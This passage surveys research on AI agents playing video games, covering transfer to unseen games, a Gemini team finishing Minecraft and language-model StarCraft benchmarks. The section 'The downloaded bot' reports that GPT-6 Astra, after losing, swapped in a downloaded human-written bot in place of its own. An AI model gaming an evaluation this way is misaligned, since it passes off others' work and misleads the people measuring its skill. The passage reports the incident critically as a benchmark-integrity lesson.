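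Cai and colleagues then tested the agent without further training. It collected fruit in DeepMind Lab, took part in a simulated search and rescue in Unreal Engine, and steered a small robot car towards a ball. A simple conversion matched its Minecraft actions to the new controls. It did better in all three settings than it had before reinforcement learning, with success in the ball task rising by up to 41%.

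This is the clearest evidence among these projects that reinforcement learning in one game can improve performance in other worlds, because the two versions of the agent differed only in whether they had this training. But the tests were narrow. The agent did not have to learn new rules, and its goal picture came from the new world, so it already had an image of the object and its surroundings. The robot car also hit obstacles and often failed when the target was more than a short distance away. Cai and colleagues blame the difference between Minecraft's textures and real ones, and suggest training in more worlds.

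### Unfamiliar controls and web games

A new game may use different keys for the same actions. In *Game-TARS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prepared their agent for this by changing the controls during training. For example, they might replace W with X in a recording and tell the agent that X now means "move forward". They also multiplied mouse movements by random factors, because the same hand movement can turn the camera further in one game than in another. An agent that had memorised one set of controls would do badly on these examples.

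ByteDance trained Game-TARS on more than 20,000 hours of play across over 500 games. Many players thought aloud as they played, and the agent learned to write similar thoughts at important moments. In the recordings, over 90% of actions repeated the previous one, so a network could predict most of them by copying the last action. Wang and colleagues therefore halved the training weight of each successive repetition. If a player holds a key for four steps, the steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Overall accuracy at predicting human actions fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on non-repeated actions rose from 12% to 39%, and the agent succeeded more often when it played.

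Game-TARS is an imitation agent, although one stage of its training is called "reinforcement fine-tuning". That stage does not use rewards from games. The agent writes a thought and predicts an action, and the program keeps the thought only if the action matches the human player's.

The researchers tested the agent without further training in four browser games, in Doom and in MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator. It beat beginners in a jumping game and a flying game, and came close to them in the others. The comparison used best scores for both the agent and the people, with the agent's taken from at least five runs, so it doesn't show how well the agent usually played. The games also paused while the agent computed its next action, an advantage that a person playing in real time doesn't have.

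In Doom, Game-TARS scored higher than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of four standard maps. Those were leading general-purpose models in 2025, but none specialised in controlling games. The comparison did not include agents trained on Doom, so it doesn't show how close an agent without that training comes to matching them. Doom was also one of the games in which too much reasoning lowered scores. An agent that wrote a thought at every step averaged 7.2, compared with 13.2 for one that wrote none. In the number puzzle 2048, reasoning at every step more than doubled the score.

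Adding recordings from other games also raised the success rate in Minecraft, which was part of the training, from 42% to 65%. Some of this increase could come from the extra training that came with the larger data set rather than from the variety of games.

### From one game to its close relatives

Training on a single game can also prepare an agent for new ones. In *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only on Genshin Impact, a large open-world game with quests, puzzles and combat. Lumine started from a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and learned entirely by imitation, first from 1,731 hours of play, then from 200 hours with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. Tan, Li and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work.

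Lumine finished the first act of the game's story, which was in its training data, in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 for new players and 53 for experts. It then travelled to Liyue, a region that was not in its training data, and played efficiently for the first hour. Later it accidentally switched off the marker that guides players to their next objective and wandered for about two hours.

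Tan and colleagues also tested Lumine in three other games "without additional training" and without changing its prompt, so the results are zero-shot. A 2026 benchmark paper incorrectly describes this transfer as following fine-tuning.

| Game | Main difference from Genshin Impact | Lumine | New human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuthering Waves | Different world and characters, similar controls and combat | Finished the first two missions in 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
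| Honkai: Star Rail | Turn-based combat, no jumping | Finished the first chapter and reached the second in 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Realistic graphics, much harder combat | Could move and fight but not complete longer tasks | – |

The human averages come from about five players, some of whom skipped dialogue while others explored, so a difference of six minutes means little. The decline across the three games is more informative, and Lumine's mistakes help explain it.

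In Honkai: Star Rail, Lumine kept trying to jump across gaps, although the game has no jump. It also did not recognise that some attacks require choosing a target. It got through battles partly because the game uses many of the same keys as Genshin Impact, where E and Q trigger special abilities and the number keys switch characters. In Star Rail, E triggers a skill, Q an ordinary attack and the number keys each character's strongest move, so pressing the usual keys often did something useful even when Lumine was wrong about the rules. It lost the final battle repeatedly and won only after lowering the difficulty.

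Black Myth: Wukong sometimes hides the health bar and other displays while the player explores. Lumine treated this as a cutscene and stood still. It also had not learned how to restore its health. These failures suggest that Lumine had learned the usual conventions of games like Genshin Impact, and that much of its success in other new games depended on those games sharing them.

### Gains that appear only after fine-tuning

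A claim that an agent "transfers to unseen games" can also refer to a test that allows practice. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos showed a picture of the player's controller on screen, with pressed buttons lit up. A program read the buttons with 96% accuracy, so the agent had actions to copy and the researchers didn't have to record players themselves.

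NitroGen chooses its next 16 gamepad actions at once from a single frame. It was trained entirely by behaviour cloning, has no language model and cannot follow instructions. Without fine-tuning, it completed some tasks in each of ten commercial games, but it may have seen parts of those games in training.

To test transfer to an unseen game, the researchers left one game out, trained NitroGen on the rest and then fine-tuned it on recordings of the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that learned the missing game from scratch, with the same recordings and computing budget for that stage. In a 3D action role-playing game with 30 hours of recordings, earlier training improved success by these relative amounts:

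| Type of task | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

The widely quoted 52% is therefore the best result for one type of task in one game, after fine-tuning. It is also a relative gain, so if the network trained from scratch had succeeded 25% of the time, the fine-tuned one would have succeeded 38% of the time, not 77%. Averaged across different amounts of data, the gain was 25% in this game and 10% in a second one, which players see from above at an angle. Magne and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller in the second game because its style and mechanics were rarer in the training videos.

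In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) moved further from the training games by fine-tuning a game-trained network on robot tasks. They recorded people playing 31 games and trained a network to infer the players' actions from the screen, as OpenAI had done for VPT in Minecraft. They then used it to label the actions in another 1,055 hours of YouTube videos from 20 games.

The labelling network worked only partly in games it had not seen. In Battlefield 6 it identified key presses with 48% accuracy, compared with 62% for a network trained on that game. Its estimates of mouse movement were wrong by a factor of about three, but a short sample of labelled play largely corrected this. In Ogu and the Secret Forest, a 2D game, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 12% for a network trained on that game.

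Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision-language model on each robot task with and without earlier training on games. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Robot test | No game training | 259 hours of human recordings | Recordings and labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, handling objects in simulation | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World, handling objects in simulation | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
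| CANVAS, navigation in simulation | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real robot arm moving a cube | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Game training helped in all four tests, but its effect depended on the kind of data. The labelled videos improved navigation but lowered the score on LIBERO, perhaps because errors in the labels do more harm when a task requires precise movements. Human recordings raised the LIBERO score, mainly by increasing success on long tasks from 54% to 94%.

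Three of these tests took place in simulation. The real robot arm made 30 attempts with each network, so the difference between 70% and 80% is only three successes. The experiment also didn't include a network given the same amount of extra training on something other than games, so it's unclear whether game skills helped or whether any practice at choosing actions from images would have helped as much.

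### How new is an "unseen" game?

The main objection to all these tests is that a game can be familiar to the agent even if it was absent from the training recordings. It may share controls, symbols and goals with games the agent has played. The vision-language model may also have learned about the game from guides, videos or screenshots on the internet. The table shows how far each risk applies to some of the main tests.

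| Test | Training in the new game | Why it may be familiar | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | None | Other survival games in training | The game came out in 2024 |
| SIMA 2 in Minecraft | None | Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft | Nothing, because the team wanted to test whether SIMA 2 could use it |
| SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds | None in the first tests | Ordinary objects and places | Genie had only just created the scenes |
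| Game-TARS in Doom | None | Shooters in training, and decades of writing about Doom | The researchers left Doom out of training |
| Lumine in Wuthering Waves | None | Very similar controls and combat | The game came out after the base model's knowledge cutoff |
| NitroGen in a held-out game | Fine-tuning | Many similar action games | The researchers removed the game from the recordings |

Wuthering Waves is the strongest answer to the worry about internet knowledge, because Lumine's base model could hardly have been trained on text about a game that did not yet exist. Lumine also called the game's monsters and characters by names from Genshin Impact, as one would expect if it was applying what it had learned in that game. But this mistake also supports the other half of the objection, that the two games have a lot in common.

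ASKA's release date is a weaker safeguard against prior knowledge. Early access began in June 2024, more than a year before SIMA 2 appeared, so Gemini could have learned something about the game. The SIMA Team suspects that the first SIMA did badly in Minecraft partly because it lacked knowledge of the game, which Gemini supplied to SIMA 2. Gemini scored low without game training, which shows that such knowledge doesn't produce skilled play by itself. But the team measured those scores in the training environments, so they don't show how much Gemini's knowledge contributed in ASKA or Minecraft.

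Prior knowledge makes a game assistant more useful, and where its skills came from hardly matters to the user. Their source matters more to researchers who want to know whether an agent can learn unfamiliar rules. They could test this by changing the recipes in a familiar game such as Minecraft and showing the new ones on the screen.

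## General-purpose language models in the same games

Most of the agents described so far learned from rewards in the games or from recordings of people playing. General-purpose language models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude are a useful comparison because their developers did not build them for any of these games. If such a model plays Minecraft or StarCraft well, its skill must come from text about the game, a general ability to plan and program, or what it learns while playing.

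General-purpose language models often play these games by writing code. They can take seconds or minutes to decide, which is too slow for a game that runs at 20 steps a second, but they can write a program that makes the fast decisions. In autumn 2026, models working this way finished Minecraft but remained far behind the best human-written StarCraft bots.

### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

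*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents from Google DeepMind killed the Ender Dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents played together in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, without human help during the run. Jeff Clune had called killing the dragon a bigger goal than obtaining a diamond.

The agents used Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, and never saw the screen. An agent wrote a short program, for instance to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The program returned text with the character's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and the agent then wrote the next program. Mineflayer handles basic actions and route planning, but not strategy. The instructions stated the goal and left the agents to plan the game and divide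 the work through the in-game chat.

The team wrote 2,783 programs. Within two hours it had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether. It then had to find the portal to the End, the dimension where the dragon lives. Players locate this portal by throwing an item called an Eye of Ender, which flies towards it. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed:

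p₁ + t₁·u₁ = p₂ + t₂·u₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the starting points, u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, and t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances. One eye started at (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). Its line crosses the other after 1,280 blocks, at about (432, −1,376). The portal room was 43 blocks from that point.

The team opened the portal after 13 hours but needed almost 14 more to kill the dragon, which killed the players 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and worked out that players could reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. Gemini's training text probably included this information about the crystals, since Minecraft guides explain what they do, but the team spent more than seven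 hours in the End before using it.

The agents also improved during the run by saving notes and code. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. All four agents used a helper function that avoids the problem, and it appears in 655 of their programs. A recurrent network can remember a maze for the length of an episode, but these agents' notes lasted more than a day and their teammates could read them.

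### How much the Minecraft run proves

The result comes from a single run. It was the first one the researchers launched, so they did not pick it from a series of failures. But a team with only a one-in-five chance of winning could also have won on its first attempt, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that one run is not enough to tell how reliably the method works.

They also say that playing from the screen remains much harder. Mineflayer reports the blocks around a player, even those behind solid rock, and the agents could read the dragon's internal state. VPT's agent, which played from the screen, had to dig for diamonds it could not see.

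On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The players still died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. They came back to life each time and often recovered the items they had dropped, so they needed persistence more than reliable skills. In the MineRL diamond task, by contrast, an episode ended when the agent died.

The team was not fast by human standards either. The four agents spent a combined 109 player-hours, while the researchers cite a median of 45 hours for people to finish the game's main story. The fastest human players finish a random world in under seven minutes.

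Gemini's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run tested whether the model could use that information to write working programs over a long period, not whether it could learn an unfamiliar game.

Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon with language models. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used the game's Peaceful setting and a fixed world chosen for fast completion. The Gemini team had no human-written tools beyond the standard library and didn't know the map in advance, so its result is stronger evidence of planning.

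### Writing a StarCraft bot in one hour

StarSkirmish is a benchmark that tests how well language models can write bots that play StarCraft: Brood War, the original StarCraft with its expansion. Each model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a bot that can only mine, the source code of three demonstration bots, and two code libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*). It can play practice games and study what happened. When the hour ends, the finished bot plays without the model, so the model's slowness doesn't affect play.

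Version 0.2 appeared on 15 October 2026 and covers nine models. Each model wrote five bots, and each bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average win rate, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37% and 39% of their games.

Astra's bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The one-hour limit probably accounts for part of this gap. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, the report on the first version, McPheeters (2026) announced plans for much longer runs because current models benefit from more time.

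The benchmark tests programming and learning from practice but tests generalisation very little, because the models could practise against all 13 opponents and the games used the same three maps throughout. The models that practised most against strong opponents generally scored highest, although Fable 5.1 did well after practising almost entirely against weaker ones. A bot tuned against known opponents might do worse against new ones, as happened to the Doom agent that had trained only against built-in bots.

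Scores also varied between attempts by the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 percentage points apart, compared with 9 for Astra's. In the first version, Astra and Opus 5.5 tied for first place. Astra's later lead could be due to the new coding tools, the higher reasoning settings or the new scoring method, because McPheeters changed all three at once.

### The downloaded bot

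On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra competed in a StarSkirmish match against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. After doing badly, Astra downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Nielsen created in 2020, and tried to use it in place of its own (Kicevski, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*). McPheeters, who identified Stardust as the top-rated human-written bot, restored Astra's earlier code and let the model continue.

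Lane (2026) treated this as attempted cheating in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*. The model was supposed to build a bot, so importing a finished one defeated the purpose of the task, whatever led the model to do it.

If McPheeters had not noticed the swap, Astra's win rate would have measured Nielsen's programming. Against Stardust, the downloaded bot should have won about half its games, because both sides would have been running the same program. Astra's own code was far weaker. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes posts in which McPheeters reported, two days later, that the model had lost 1,000 games and won none.

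A win rate measures how strong a program is, but anyone using it to measure a model's skill also has to inspect the code to see who wrote it. Version 0.2 gives the models no internet access, which prevents another download. A model could still reproduce parts of a public bot that it saw in training, and every entrant starts with some human-written code. Hand-written rules had similarly made the results of the Doom contests harder to interpret.

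### Playing StarCraft live

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play Brood War live instead of writing a bot beforehand. Astra at its highest reasoning setting won all 18 of its games, and Claude Fable won 15 of 18. But their opponents were other language models, and Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level. He thought a human beginner who built gun turrets beside the enemy base would have won every game.

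Slow reactions were a large part of the problem. The ten highest-ranked entries made between 8 and 26 actions a minute, while AlphaStar's Terran agent averaged 183 effective actions a minute on the StarCraft II ladder. Older models tended to play as if the game would pause for them, and opponents destroyed their bases while they were generating their next commands. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands and never produced a combat unit. Astra and its OpenAI predecessors often sent a single worker to harass the enemy base, which worked because the opposing model could take dozens of seconds to respond.

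Lowering the reasoning setting did not reliably improve results. Astra took twice as many actions per minute at its lowest setting as at its highest, but won 14 games instead of 18. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at its low and medium settings than at its highest, though differences of one or two wins in 18 games could easily be due to chance.

Coordination was another weakness. Some models created separate helper agents for the economy, unit production and the army, but these agents barely communicated. The army agent had no information that the other agents were trying to build up a larger force, so it often sent each new soldier to attack alone.

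### Playing from the screen

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can play from images, as people do. The benchmark has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, the endless-running game Temple Run 2 and a Minecraft clone. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and returns one action. In one version of the test, it controls the keyboard and mouse directly; in the other, it chooses a named action, such as "move forward", which a fixed program converts into key presses.

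The benchmark reads the game's internal data to measure success and partial progress. For example, if a task requires 20 coins and the model collects 15, its progress is 0.75 but the attempt counts as a failure. Ouyang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and control method. The models often made some progress, but even the best combination performed far worse than humans.

The game normally pauses while the model thinks, so slow responses can't explain these failures. The models had particular trouble with timing, navigation and coordinating long sequences of actions. A variant called GameWorld-RT keeps the game running, so a correct action may also arrive too late. For example, a character can fall off a platform during a two-second delay.

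These results date from April 2026, before Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. But Gemini without game training had also done badly in SIMA 2's 3D games, and leading models of 2025 had mostly scored below Game-TARS in Doom.

### Comparison with trained agents

The table compares three of these tests with three trained agents.

| | What it observes | Reaction speed | Earlier knowledge of the game | Reported cost |
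|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini team in Minecraft | Text, including blocks hidden behind rock | About 2 minutes 20 seconds between programs for each player, with faster reactions inside a program | Extensive, from training data | $520 to $1,040 in model use |
| StarSkirmish bots | Game data | The bot reacts without waiting for the model | The model's training data, plus example bots and libraries | One hour of model use per bot |
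| GameWorld models | Screenshots | The game waits, except in GameWorld-RT | Training data, plus rules and controls in the prompt | – |
| AlphaStar | Visible units and map data | 370 milliseconds between observations on average | 971,000 human games | 12 agents, each using 32 processors for 44 days |
| VPT | Screen image | 20 actions a second | 70,000 hours of video | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, for cloning only |
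| DreamerV3 | Screen image, inventory and health | 20 actions a second | None | 1 graphics processor for 9 days |

The Gemini team achieved a harder goal than VPT or DreamerV3, but it had much more information about its surroundings and never had to recognise a tree in an image. DreamerV3 had to learn from rewards that a wooden pickaxe leads to a stone one, whereas Gemini could recall the whole sequence from text. These results therefore don't show that a language model learns Minecraft better than a reinforcement learning agent.

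Models can partly make up for their slow reactions by writing programs. In Minecraft, one background program kept a character afloat without waiting for Gemini's next decision. This works when the model can foresee a problem and write a rule for it. A StarCraft opponent creates many situations that are harder to anticipate, which may be one reason an hour of programming was not enough to beat the strongest bots.

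The costs also arise at different times. A trained agent uses most of its computing power before its first serious match and needs only its finished network for later games. A language model that plays live costs money in every game. The ten highest-ranked entries in Brood War Bench cost between $0.42 and $21 a game, and 1,000 games with Astra at its highest setting would cost about $10,500. These prices don't show what it cost to train the model, which its developer can spread over many other uses.

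Once a model has written a bot, the bot can play any number of games without the repeated expense of running the model. In StarSkirmish, GPT-6.1 Sol came second and cost just over a tenth as much per run as Astra.
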